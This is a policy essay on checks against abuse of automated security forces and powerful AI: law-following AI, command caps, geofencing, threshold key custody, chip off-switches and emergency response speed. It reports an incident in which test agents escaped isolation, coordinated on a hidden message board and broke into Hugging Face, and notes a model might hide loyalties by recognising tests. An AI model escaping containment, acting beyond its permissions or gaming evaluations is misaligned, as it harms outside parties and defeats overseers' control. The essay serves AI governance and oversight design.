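Soldiers often obey unlawful orders. In Los Angeles in 2025, troops carried out a mission that a judge later found violated the Posse Comitatus Act. A soldier on the street can rarely tell whether an order is lawful, and may go to prison for guessing wrong. One refusal may also change little. In 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his army against the protesters in Beijing. The army entered the city under other officers, and a military court sentenced him to five years in prison.

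Refusal seems to work when it spreads. The political scientist Naunihal Singh interviewed participants in Ghana's coups and concluded that soldiers mostly try to end up on the winning side, so each acts on what he expects the others to do. A few hesitant officers can make the rest less sure that the plan will succeed.

Automated forces would lack the variety found among human soldiers. A thousand robots running the same model will probably respond to the same order in much the same way. If the designers got the rules right, the whole force might refuse an order that most human soldiers would have obeyed, but if they got them wrong, there would be no reluctant officer to refuse. Automation therefore doesn't have to weaken the check that refusal provides, but it makes the outcome depend heavily on a few design decisions made years before the crisis.

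Machines can also leave better evidence than human officers, who can agree over the phone to keep no notes. Many AI systems write out their reasoning as they work and automatically record what they do, and other AI systems can search those records for signs of abuse. But the records help only if somebody independent can read them. Government contracts often forbid AI companies to keep any data, and much of what armies and intelligence services do is secret.

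Automation has not yet removed people from security forces. The US Air Force has needed well over 100 people, including pilots, mechanics and analysts, to keep one Predator or Reaper drone patrol flying around the clock. The Pentagon said in June 2026 that its AI does not select or strike targets on its own and that a human is "always in the loop" for critical decisions.

DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, argues in *The End of the Loop* (2026) that the phrase "human in the loop" sets no minimum for what the human has to do. He gives the example of a driver using adaptive cruise control, who is in the loop if the loop means driving the car, but is only watching if it means keeping a safe distance from the car in front. In the same way, an officer who approves 200 targets an hour without looking at them is still in the loop. Some commanders have also wanted to move people further from each decision.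 In 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, who led the command that defends American territory, told senators that the military had to move from a human "in the loop" to a human "on the loop", who supervises and can step in.

The Pentagon's targeting doctrine has since moved in this direction. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the department approved a revision in April 2026 without announcing it. The revision foresees systems in which AI starts an action and humans monitor it, and says future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". It also acknowledges that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas, and calls for ethical guidelines but does not supply them.

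### Drones and AI in use at home

Within their own countries, police and soldiers have so far used drones mostly to watch people. During the Los Angeles protests of June 2025, US Customs and Border Protection flew Predator drones over the city to support immigration officers. Immigration agents also began using a phone app, Mobile Fortify, that compares a person's face with government photographs. The app can influence whom agents decide to detain, though the agents still make the arrests.

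Since March 2025, a task force set up by Haiti's prime minister has attacked gangs with drones carrying explosives. Residents and activists said a strike in the capital that September killed at least eight children. The case shows that a government facing a security crisis may use military technology in its own cities before it has decided who will supervise it. People flew these drones, however, so the case is not evidence about autonomous weapons.

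### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is an internal Department of Defense policy, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, issued in 2012 and updated in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before deployment, but the deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need.

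Michael Horowitz, then the official in charge of the policy, told reporters in 2023 that the directive did not prohibit the development of "any particular weapon system", Breaking Defense reported.

It also has no separate rule for use inside the United States. It covers the Pentagon's weapons wherever they are, but not those of the Department of Homeland Security or a city's police. It does not cover unarmed machines either, so it would not apply to a line of robots that blocked a street using only their weight.

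The government can withdraw the directive at any time, because no statute requires it. Congress has added reporting requirements, but no veto. Under a law from December 2023, the Pentagon must tell the defence committees within 30 days if it changes the directive, so a president could cancel it during a crisis and lawfully notify them up to 30 days later. The following year's defence act requires annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029.

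In June 2026 President Trump ordered a new version by 3 September and yearly reviews after that, but by early December there was no clear public sign of the new version. His order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), calls for autonomous weapons that "respect the chain of command". It defines that chain as serving a lawful objective and holds commanders responsible for protecting civil liberties. But it does not require a machine to refuse an unlawful order, and it gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. The civil liberties group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), dismissed the memorandum's references to constitutional rights as "lip service".

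The Pentagon does not always follow its softer guidelines either, such as its "responsible AI" principles. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials from 10 of the department's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials from four projects said their requirements were not aligned with the principles. Officials from three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The sample was small, and some projects were at an early stage. But the office that teaches the principles had filled only three of its ten posts and was unlikely to fill the rest.

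Officials are also under pressure to approve weapons faster. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to complete legal reviews of anti-drone weapons within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, and to treat delay as a risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The memo left the rules on using such weapons unchanged. A 10-day review is sensible for a weapon that shoots down hostile drones, but it would be far too short for a system that might one day have to decide whether an order is constitutional.

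### Law-following AI

Law-following AI is designed to refuse instructions that would break the law, whoever gives them. The legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and three colleagues set out the idea at length in 2025, contrasting it with "AI henchmen", which obey their users whether or not an instruction is legal. A law-following system would check an order against the relevant rules before acting. It would carry out a clearly lawful order, refuse a clearly unlawful one, and ask for human advice when it was unsure.

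Before buying an automated security system, a government could test whether it refuses unlawful orders. Testers could give it thousands of simulated orders, including unlawful ones disguised as routine work, and count how often it obeyed unlawful orders and how often it refused lawful ones without good reason. Armies can't easily run such an experiment on soldiers. A system with a secret loyalty might still pass if it could recognise a test.

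It is hard to decide which laws the system should follow and how sure it must be that an order is illegal before it refuses. Traffic law, for example, shouldn't stop an ambulance drone. Forethought suggests a more modest requirement, under which government AI would only have to refuse to help undermine the constitutional order. That is easier to justify than asking a machine to interpret every statute, although someone would still have to define what counts as undermining the constitution.

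### Limits on who can command the machines

Other proposals restrict what a single person can order, so they depend less on the machine's judgement.

A cap would limit how many armed machines one person can direct. Each machine would accept commands only from particular accounts, and the network would block the assignment of more than a fixed number of machines to any account. That number would have to be low, because small groups have carried out successful coups. Forethought cites coups by 60 soldiers in Dahomey in 1967 and 10 in Ghana in 1981. These coups succeeded because the rest of the army stood aside, so a cap works best if other units can still intervene.

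The Pentagon is instead planning to put autonomous weapons under more centralised command. Hegseth wants an Autonomous Warfare Command by 1 October 2027. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says the president could create it without a new law if he notified Congress within 60 days, though the Senate would have to confirm its commander. A Senate committee's draft of the next defence act would authorise a similar body. In *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, Vincent (2026) reported on 2 December that planning had moved on to near-term deadlines. One general would not necessarily control every armed robot, because the Army and the other services are building their own autonomous units. But it would be easier to cap the number of machines under the command before it exists than to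 take machines away from it later.

Geographic limits, often called geofencing, would stop a machine from working in a particular area. For example, armed drones on home soil could be designed not to start outside a military base unless somebody entered a code. The directive already requires a weapon to stop or request an operator's input if it can't keep an attack within the area its commander intended. However, software limits are easy to remove. In January 2025 the drone maker DJI stopped blocking its American customers from flying in restricted zones and began showing them warnings instead. An attacker can also send a drone false satellite signals so that it miscalculates its position. A more robust design would keep the limit in a tamper-resistant chip and check satellite data against images from the machine's cameras.

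A government could also require several people to approve an order before the machines accept it. Two officers must act together to launch an American nuclear missile from its silo, which prevents one rogue officer from firing it. But the rule gives neither officer a veto over a valid order from the president, who can order a launch alone. If the purpose is to restrain a president, at least one approver must be someone the president can't dismiss.

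Tamper-evident logs make abuse harder to hide. Each entry includes a short code that the software calculates from the previous entry, so if anyone alters an old entry, the later codes no longer match. If the machines send the latest code to a court or legislature every few minutes, officials can't secretly rewrite the whole log. A gap in the messages would also be a warning. The log would record orders but not stop them, and it could contain information that was false when it was entered.

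Buying from several independent suppliers reduces the chance that one hidden loyalty or software flaw affects the whole force. The White House memorandum tells agencies to bring in models from multiple vendors, mainly to get the best models and avoid depending on one company. Having several suppliers won't restrain a leader who can give each job to whichever system is most obedient. The memorandum also pushes suppliers towards obedience. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), reads it as ordering agencies to end contracts with companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. If all the suppliers drop their restrictions, having three provides little more protection than having one.

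### An order to disperse a legislature

Suppose a president has lawfully declared an emergency after a cyberattack, and the legislature plans to vote at 9 p.m. to end the emergency. At 7 p.m. he orders 300 security robots to surround the legislature's building, remove everyone inside and let nobody in. He says the police have found a bomb.

A law-following system would probably refuse a president's order to "disperse the legislature", but it might obey an order to clear the building because of a bomb, which is normally lawful. The system could ask whether the building's own security staff had requested help and whether members could meet somewhere else. But officials working for the president would supply the answers, and they might lie.

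A geographic limit would be more reliable. If the robots could not approach the building without a code from the legislature's presiding officer, they would not have to judge whether the order was legal. The presiding officer could ask his own staff about the bomb. The limit would also have to cover any backup meeting place, or the president could wait until the members moved there and then have the robots surround them.

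With a cap of 30 robots per commander, the president would need ten commanders to agree, and several refusals would leave gaps in the cordon. Requiring the defence minister's approval would help much less, since presidents usually choose loyal ministers, and Yoon's defence minister had recommended martial law. If three suppliers had each provided 100 robots and one supplier's model refused, the other 200 robots might still be enough to block the doors.

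The log could not open those doors either, but if it alerted the presiding officer and a court at 7:01, members would have almost two hours to reach the chamber, call journalists and ask a judge for help.

These limits would do little harm if the bomb were real. Human police could clear the building while somebody found the presiding officer or a deputy. An attack by gunmen with their own drones would be harder to handle under these limits, because the police might need the robots at once. The legislature could name in advance several people who can release the robots, including some who work outside the building.

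### Who decides what the law requires?

American agencies usually treat the Justice Department's legal opinions as binding. If a law-following system did the same, the president's lawyers would decide what it could refuse, which would remove most of the protection.

Following the courts would be better, but it is complicated in practice because their rulings can change. A judge ruled against the Los Angeles deployment in June 2025, and an appeals court suspended that ruling a week later. In December the judge again ordered the deployment to end, and within days the appeals court let that part of his order take effect. A machine that followed the latest ruling would have refused to take part, then obeyed for about six months, and then refused again. Human soldiers were in the same position, so the problem is not specific to AI. Still, law-following AI can't stop an abuse that the courts have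 not yet recognised.

A short list of acts that no official can authorise would cover the most dangerous cases. Automated forces might refuse any order to arrest judges, seize uncounted ballots or keep legislators out of their chamber, whatever legal argument came with it. On everything else, they could follow court orders.

Whoever writes that list gains power over the armed forces. If the developer writes it, an unelected company can decide what a country's army may do, which was the Pentagon's complaint about Anthropic. If the executive writes it, a president can change it in a software update. A legislature has the best claim, but a party with a majority like that of El Salvador's ruling party could rewrite the list to suit its leader. Publishing the list and delaying every change by a few months would at least give opponents time to object, and independent testers could check that the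 machines follow the published version.

The rules might also fail in a real emergency. A machine trained to believe that soldiers must never do police work might have refused Eisenhower's order to protect the students at Little Rock from the mob. An enemy could exploit the rules by forging a court order or giving the machines clever arguments that their own side was acting illegally. Forethought acknowledges that such rules may slow down the use of AI, and that protecting democracy only matters if the democracy "survives foreign competition". Congress could limit the slowdown by applying the strictest rules only at home.

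A machine that refuses a doubtful order could pass it to human soldiers or police, who could carry it out if they thought it was right and answer for it afterwards. A mistaken refusal would then only delay the order, and an unlawful order would again need many people's cooperation. An army that had replaced nearly all its soldiers couldn't do this, so a legislature that wanted to keep the option would have to set a minimum number of trained human troops before the army let the rest go.

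## Can control of AI systems be divided among several parties in a crisis?

An official with sole control of a powerful AI system can misuse it without anyone else's cooperation. Under multi-party custody, no person or body can operate, release or switch off the system alone. The basic cryptography dates from 1979, and nuclear forces and internet engineers use similar rules. Some forms of joint control could work for AI today, but the hardware that would make them hard to bypass exists only as designs.

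### What the parties would control

Several parties could share control of a model's weights, the compute that runs it, permission to use its dangerous capabilities, or the power to switch it off and restart it. Sharing one of these achieves little if one party controls the rest. For example, five people might guard the weights while a single minister decides what the running model does.

During the June 2026 restrictions, control of Claude Mythos 5 was divided among several parties. Anthropic had the weights, Amazon supplied some of the compute, and Commerce Secretary Lutnick decided who could use the model without a licence. Anthropic could switch the model off, and Lutnick could in effect make it do so. Control wasn't joint, because Lutnick could change the list of users who didn't need a licence without anyone else's agreement.

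Several people would have to agree before anyone decrypted or moved the model's weights, which should stop anyone from making a private copy. They would also have to approve large computing jobs before the chips started work. A narrower form of joint control covers only dangerous capabilities. The model keeps running for everyone, but a request to look for weaknesses in a power grid, for example, needs several approvals. The rules for switching a system off can differ from the rules for restarting it.

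### How a threshold scheme works

In a threshold scheme, at least k of n keyholders must agree before an action can happen. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. With ordinary locks, they would need 462 locks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys. Shamir's method instead encodes a secret in a curve and gives each keyholder one point on it, so that any k points are enough to recover the secret.

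Suppose the secret is the number 7, and any three of five people should be able to recover it. A real key would have dozens of digits, but the method is the same:

1. Choose a prime number larger than the secret and the number of people, such as 17. All the arithmetic wraps round at 17, as hours do on a clock, so 24 becomes 7.
2. Pick two random numbers, such as 4 and 2, and use them to draw the curve y = 7 + 4x + 2x². It crosses the vertical axis at the secret, 7.
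3. Give each person one point on the curve. For x = 1 to 5, the shares are 13, 6, 3, 4 and 9.
4. Destroy the original secret and the curve.
5. When three people agree, they combine their points to find where the curve crosses the axis. For the first three people, the sum is 3 × 13 − 3 × 6 + 3 = 24, which wraps round to 7.

Two people who combine their points learn nothing about the secret, because for every possible secret from 0 to 16, exactly one curve of this kind passes through both points, and all 17 are equally likely.

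The group can also replace its shares without changing the secret, by drawing a new curve that crosses the axis at the same place. A thief then can't combine a share stolen before the replacement with one stolen after it. Shamir showed that some people can hold more shares than others. In his example, signing a company's cheques takes three shares and the president holds three, so the president can sign alone. A government could announce a three-share rule for an AI system and quietly give its leader three shares.

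When a secret key is split into shares, the person who splits it briefly knows the whole key, and so does anyone who reassembles it. Newer methods let a group create a key together and sign an order without ever putting the key in one place.

That solves the problem for orders but not for model weights, which the chips need in usable form to run the model. Someone who controls the machines may be able to copy the weights then. Some chips have a protected area that hides data even from the machine's owner. But in April 2026, Ansari reported in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that this protection did not yet cover jobs spread over many AI chips, which frontier models require, although Nvidia had indicated that it would add such coverage.

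### How many keys?

Suppose each of five custodians has a 10 percent chance of being corrupt and, separately, a 10 percent chance of being unavailable when a legitimate request arrives. If the custodians are independent of each other, the risks are:

| Keys needed | Enough custodians are corrupt to abuse the system | Too few are available for a legitimate action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 10% | 10% |
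| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

The figure for three of five is the chance that at least three custodians are corrupt. The chance that three particular custodians are corrupt and the other two are honest is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.081 percent. There are ten ways to choose the three, so the chance that exactly three are corrupt is 0.81 percent. The small chance that four or all five are corrupt raises the total to about 0.86 percent.

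Requiring keys from three of five custodians, rather than relying on a single custodian, cuts both the risk of abuse and the risk that a legitimate request fails by more than 90 percent. Requiring four keys makes abuse much rarer still, but about one in twelve legitimate requests then fails.

The table somewhat understates the chance that a legitimate action is blocked, because a corrupt custodian could also refuse to approve it. Counting such refusals, each custodian has a 19 percent chance of failing to approve a legitimate action. The chance that the action is blocked then rises from 0.9 percent to about 5 percent if three of five custodians must approve, and to about 24 percent if four of five must.

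### When one official appoints all five

These figures depend on the custodians being independent. If a president appoints all five, and there is a 10 percent chance that he is corrupt and fills every post with loyalists, the chance of abuse when three of five keys are required is about 10.8 percent, slightly worse than trusting one person. Requiring four keys lowers it only to 10.04 percent.

Suppose instead that the president appoints two custodians and other bodies independently choose the remaining three. Under a three-key rule, a corrupt president must find one more corrupt custodian, and the total risk of abuse falls to about 3.5 percent. Under a four-key rule, he must find two more, and the risk falls to about 0.3 percent. It therefore makes sense to settle who appoints the custodians before deciding how many keys to require.

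Custodians can also become unavailable at the same time. If a cyberattack had a 5 percent chance of cutting off all five, legitimate action would fail at least 5 percent of the time, however reliable each person was. Combined with the 10 percent figure used above, this risk would make a three-of-five rule fail about 6 percent of the time. Custodians should therefore work in different places, use different networks and have a way to meet in person.

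### The locks on nuclear weapons

Nuclear forces have the best-known rules of this kind. Besides the two-officer rule for missile silos, they use coded locks called permissive action links, which stop someone who captures a weapon from using it without the code. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) cites these locks as a precedent for joint control of AI chips.

US nuclear command is a weaker precedent for divided control than it looks, because the president can order a launch alone. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* traces this "sole authority" mainly to policy tradition, first written down in 1948. The president may consult military advisers, but the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021) explains that they must then transmit and carry out the order. In a 2021 memo to Congress, General Mark Milley, then the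 country's most senior officer, described himself as part of the "chain of communication".

Dumbacher writes in *Who Can Start Nuclear War?* that past reforms tried to prevent a launch by a rogue commander or by mistake, whereas reformers now worry more about an unwise first strike. The Nuclear Threat Initiative reports that Ernest Moniz, a former energy secretary, and Sam Nunn, a former senator, argue that launch procedures favour speed over consultation. Sole authority to launch has a serious justification, since incoming missiles could land before a committee met. But copying the nuclear rules for AI would protect the system from junior staff while leaving the head of government unchecked.

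People inside an organization may also bypass a lock because they value speed. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that the Air Force for years kept the unlocking code for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros so that it could not delay a launch. The Air Force has denied ever using that code. Whether or not it did, an AI agency could undermine its own safeguard if busy custodians left their keys with one assistant.

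### The keyholders of the internet's root key

The domain name system converts names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. A master key, the root key, is the starting point for the digital signatures that let computers detect forged records. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates the system, has shared control of that key with outsiders since 2010.

ICANN keeps the key in tamper-resistant devices at two secure sites, one in California and one in Virginia. Each site has seven volunteers from the internet's technical community, and using the device there normally requires smart cards belonging to three of them. The volunteers meet about four times a year, mostly alternating between the sites, to approve signatures for the next few months, and anyone can watch online. Another seven people hold shares that can help restore a backup, and five of the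 seven are needed to do so. None of these people can switch off the internet, despite some popular accounts, but if the meetings stopped for long enough, the signatures would expire and many computers would start rejecting genuine addresses.

In February 2020 a safe at the California site would not open, and a locksmith had to drill through it, which delayed the ceremony by several days. Then the pandemic stopped the volunteers from travelling. For the April ceremony, several of them sent ICANN the keys to their deposit boxes, and ICANN's staff used the cards inside while the volunteers watched remotely. The staff also prepared nine months of signatures instead of the usual three, in case nobody could meet later in the year.

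The workaround was sensible and very public, and the system kept working, but it also gave one organisation enough keys to act alone. A government managing an AI emergency would find similar reasons to collect everybody's keys, and it might do so in secret. An AI law should therefore specify in advance who replaces a custodian who can't travel, and should bar the agency seeking approval from serving as the replacement.

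### Chips that need several signatures

Software can already require several approvals. Cloud companies routinely suspend accounts and limit how many chips a customer can use, so they could also require three signatures before starting a large job. But their administrators might be able to override such a rule, and so might a government that took over the data center. Researchers have therefore proposed building the check into the chip.

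*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) presents the most detailed design. Engineers would scatter thousands of small "security blocks" through each AI chip. Each block has a usage allowance of zero when the chip is switched on. The block sends out a random number, and an outside authority returns a licence signed for that number only, so nobody can reuse an old licence. The block checks the signature and adds to its allowance, which falls as the chip works. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops a small but essential circuit, and the chip's calculations fail.

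The chip is designed to stop unless its licence is renewed, because no one can reliably send an "off" signal to a stolen chip in a shielded building. To get round this, a thief would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about half a percent of the area of an Nvidia H100. He suggests requiring several independent parties to use the signing keys together, so that stealing one key isn't enough, but he doesn't specify who those parties should be.

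Other designs would let states share control. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes chips that accept new rules only if all or a large fraction of the participating countries have signed them. No country could then suddenly abandon an agreement by rewriting the rules on its own chips. A simpler version would give each bloc of countries the power to disable much of the others' AI compute, mainly as leverage in negotiations.

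None of this is close to use. Ansari found no prototype of multi-party control over training runs and rated the idea speculative. Designers had not settled how to choose the signatories, how to manage their keys, or what to do if one doesn't respond. Hardware off-switches were further along but still needed basic development. Ansari cites one estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. Even if work had started in April 2026, enough chips would not have them until late 2031 at the earliest.

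Signatories also need to know what they are approving. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* points out that the details of a training run may be commercially or personally sensitive, and that everyone with a veto gains a great deal of power over technical progress. But a signatory who sees too little will trust whoever made the request, so their approval won't serve as an independent check.

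### Sharing access to dangerous capabilities

Another approach is to let several institutions use the same powerful model, so that none has an advantage over the bodies meant to check it. Forethought recommends giving trusted bodies outside the executive, including legislators from several parties and independent auditors, the same level of access as the head of state. They would also need enough computing power, since a legislature with the best model but only a few chips could still be outmatched.

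Forethought would give different groups access to different capabilities. Organisations that secure critical systems would get hacking abilities first, while several parties monitored them. Fewer people would have the ability to design weapons, and both the executive and the legislature would oversee it. Forethought would share general skills in strategy and analysis much more widely, because it thinks publishing them carries little danger and letting one leader alone have them carries a large one.

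Each extra person with access to an AI capability adds some risk of a leak. For the most dangerous requests, requiring several people's approval is better than sharing access, because it adds people who can refuse a request without adding people who can use the capability alone. Developers may need versions of a model without safeguards for research. Forethought suggests letting staff use these versions only through a system that records every request, or only with several people's approval.

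Companies and governments could do much of this with ordinary software, but access to AI models is currently unequal. The voluntary scheme that President Trump ordered in June 2026 offers the executive early access to new models. Legislatures, Forethought notes, often lack both access and the capacity to use it.

### A charter written before the crisis

A government might respond to an AI emergency by merging the leading developers into one national project. That could slow a dangerous race and make model weights easier to protect from foreign spies. But no independent developer of similar ability would remain to check the project's models for hidden loyalties, and the army might depend on a single supplier.

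Forethought expects officials to design such a project in a hurry, using whichever plan is already available. It wants somebody to write a better plan in advance, one that gives the project a board drawn from several institutions, compulsory outside audits, oversight that works for secret material, and an end date. It also wants the plan to stop any one company from controlling everything the project needs. Forethought prefers a partnership with companies to nationalisation, and would let several organisations sell access to the resulting models.

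Such a charter should name the appointing bodies and cap the number of seats each can fill. It could list the decisions that need the board's keys, such as copying the weights, removing safeguards or giving the army a new model. Auditors should report directly to the legislature. The project should also record a digital fingerprint of each model, a short code calculated from its weights, and store it in several places so anyone can later check whether somebody has altered the weights.

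The end date could be enforced technically as well as legally. If the board's approvals expired after 90 days, the system would stop accepting new work until enough custodians renewed them. Officials who wanted to continue would have to persuade the custodians to renew, whereas an ordinary sunset clause relies on officials to stop on their own.

In the United States, the Constitution makes a mixed board harder to set up. The Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that Congress can't itself appoint officials who carry out federal law, so congressional leaders probably couldn't name voting members of a federal agency. A contract might achieve part of the same result. Forethought suggests contracts that give the company and the government each a veto over especially dangerous projects, so one veto would be held outside the executive branch.

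### Should switching off take fewer keys than restarting?

Any worker can press the emergency stop on a factory machine, because an unnecessary stop usually does less harm than an injury. The same reasoning supports requiring fewer keys to switch off an AI system than to restart it or take it over.

When chips need regular licences, the number of custodians required to approve a renewal determines how many it takes to stop the system. If four of five must approve, any two can stop it by refusing, whereas if only three must approve, it takes three. A refusal takes effect only when the current licence runs out. Petrie suggests licences lasting several days, so that a broken network connection doesn't disable legitimate users, but that is too slow to stop an AI agent that is attacking a hospital. Custodians would need a separate "stop now" command for chips they can still reach.

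Making it easy to stop a system and hard to restart it has a cost. If any two of five custodians can switch off a model and four must agree to restart it, the two can keep it off for as long as they like. They could use that power to punish the developer or extract a favour. I think a short pause with few keys would be safer than an indefinite shutdown:

| Action | Keys needed out of five |
|---|---|
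| Pause the model for everyone, for up to 72 hours | 2 |
| Extend the pause, or end it early | 3 |
| Suspend the model for everyone except the government | 4 |
| Take over the compute or copy the weights | 4, including one from outside the executive |

With the figures used earlier, at least two custodians would be available for a justified pause 99.95 percent of the time. The chance that at least two were corrupt and could order an unjustified pause would be 8.1 percent, but that pause would end after three days unless a third person joined them. A ban on repeating a two-key pause over the same facts would stop them from renewing it forever. A suspension that exempts the government takes four keys because it works much like a takeover.

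### Copies, coercion and deadlock

Custodians control only the copies they know about. If an employee has already taken the weights, even a perfect five-key system cannot prevent the stolen copy from being used. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* adds that running a trained model takes far less computing power than training it, so a rule that applies only to large groups of chips would miss someone using a copy on a small group. Joint custody therefore has to begin before a takeover, while the developer can still account for every copy.

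A threshold also offers little protection if a president can arrest the custodians. In South Korea, President Yoon tried to arrest party leaders, who are the kind of people a legislature might choose as custodians. Keeping the custodians' names secret would make them harder to find, but the public couldn't check who had appointed them. It would be better to publish the names and spread the custodians across several cities, perhaps with one in an allied country. A foreign custodian couldn't act alone under any of the rules in the table, though many governments would still object.

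Each custodian could also have a second code to use under threat. It would appear to work, but it would alert the other custodians and freeze the request. If enough of them were still free, they could then issue new shares to everyone except the compromised custodian.

Honest custodians may disagree for good reasons, and this may block a legitimate action. Others may withhold approval to win an unrelated concession. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a more dangerous kind of deadlock, in which one country secretly finds a way around the restrictions on everyone's chips. If fixing the flaw requires every country's signature, that country can refuse to sign and remain the only one free of the restrictions. Requiring fewer signatures for security repairs would reduce this risk, but someone could then disguise a harmful change as a repair.

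Custodians can also lose their keys. Petrie warns that if an attacker destroyed every key that could sign licences, the chips would stop working permanently. He recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places. Those backups also need a threshold, or whoever keeps them becomes the single custodian the arrangement was meant to avoid.

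## How fast must a government act, and which safeguards slow it down?

Before a government can stop a dangerous AI system, someone has to detect the danger, trace its source, decide what to do and carry out the decision. Legal safeguards mainly slow the decision. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 gives a rough measure of how long each stage takes, because both companies involved published detailed dates.

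### The Hugging Face incident, day by day

OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several of its models, including a research model it never planned to release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were meant to be isolated from the internet. They escaped this isolation and searched other companies' systems for answers to their test.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
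|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff decide that the test can continue |
| 5–7 July | After an outage, OpenAI takes the affected server offline, blocks the weaknesses it knows about and resumes testing |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
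| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which cuts off their access on 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is behind it |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI starts a new investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were the likely cause and begins containing them |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the research model and its relatives, including one version that it finds only on the last day |
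| August | OpenAI pauses some training of its newest models |

Hugging Face detected the problem quickly, but OpenAI was slow to do so. Hugging Face shut the intruders out two days after they entered its main systems, according to the blogger Dubach. OpenAI's agents had been back on the internet for 11 days before the alert of 19 July. OpenAI says its current monitoring system, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. It made this estimate with the benefit of hindsight.

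Finding the culprit took another week after the intrusion ended. Hugging Face had reported the attack to the police as the work of an unknown party. On 17 July OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected its data. Three days later it contacted Hugging Face again about stolen Hugging Face passwords and keys it had found while investigating its own agents. Hugging Face had already cancelled them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) identifies this exchange as the moment when OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident. Both were willing to talk, and they were lucky that the agents had left clear traces, which a malicious attacker would have hidden.

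*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that on 27 June staff traced the suspicious activity to the agents' message board and still let the test run. This was the worst decision, and staff made it quickly, with no judge, legislator or keyholder slowing them down.

Carrying out the shutdown took longer than deciding on it. OpenAI's technical report says the company stopped the hacking tests soon after investigating the alert of 19 July. It had shut down the known work involving the research model's family by 23 July and all related training by 25 July, but it found one more little-used version on 29 July. In June, Anthropic had needed only hours to withdraw two public models. A company can easily close a service that customers reach through a single access point, but it may have to search for internal copies of a model.

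A government with a shutdown power could have done little on 16 July, because nobody knew which company to send the order to. If it had guessed, it might have chosen the wrong company. The security expert Bruce Schneier asks readers to imagine that the model had come from a Chinese company: "This would be an international crisis" (Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*).

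If the law had required a judge's approval and this had taken six hours, the response, which lasted from 11 to 29 July, would have been less than 2 percent longer. But this is only one incident, and Hugging Face had ended the intrusion by itself. A six-hour delay would matter much more if officials already knew the source and the attack was still going on.

### Should everyone else defer to the executive?

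The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argued in *Terror in the Balance* (2007) that courts and legislatures should defer to the executive during an emergency. In their view, a competent government can usually gain more security only by giving up some liberty, and an emergency makes security more valuable. They thought the executive should choose the new balance because it can move fast, keep secrets and draw on intelligence that judges lack. For the same reasons, they thought judges who second-guess the executive are more likely to make things worse in an emergency than in normal times.

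Critics say that frightened officials overreact, but Posner and Vermeule replied that fear can also make people pay attention, and that judges and legislators get frightened too. Critics also say that emergency powers only ever grow. Posner and Vermeule replied that governments have often given powers back, and that nobody had explained why powers should only grow. The American emergencies that presidents have renewed for decades suggest one reason, which is that officials find it safer to keep a power than to end it.

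Vermeule (2008) described a "rational legislature" as one that updates its estimate of a danger as evidence arrives and gives the executive new power to match. By that standard, granting many new powers soon after an attack could be sensible rather than panicked.

Stephen Holmes, a law professor at New York University, thought this way of arguing misunderstood emergencies. *In Case of Emergency* (Holmes, 2009) begins in a hospital room where his daughter lay in a coma and needed a transfusion. One nurse held the blood and another held the daughter's chart. They read the details aloud to each other, then swapped and read them again. They did this because it was an emergency. People in a hurry make mistakes they would normally catch, and the wrong blood can kill a patient.

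Holmes thought that rules help governments act fast. NYU Law quotes him as writing that the Bush administration, by dismantling checks, had gained the flexibility "to shoot first and aim afterward". He also doubted that giving up liberty reliably increases security, because a government with limited resources faces many threats at once, and acting against one can leave it more exposed to another. For example, switching off a model to stop a hacker could also stop others from using it to defend a hospital.

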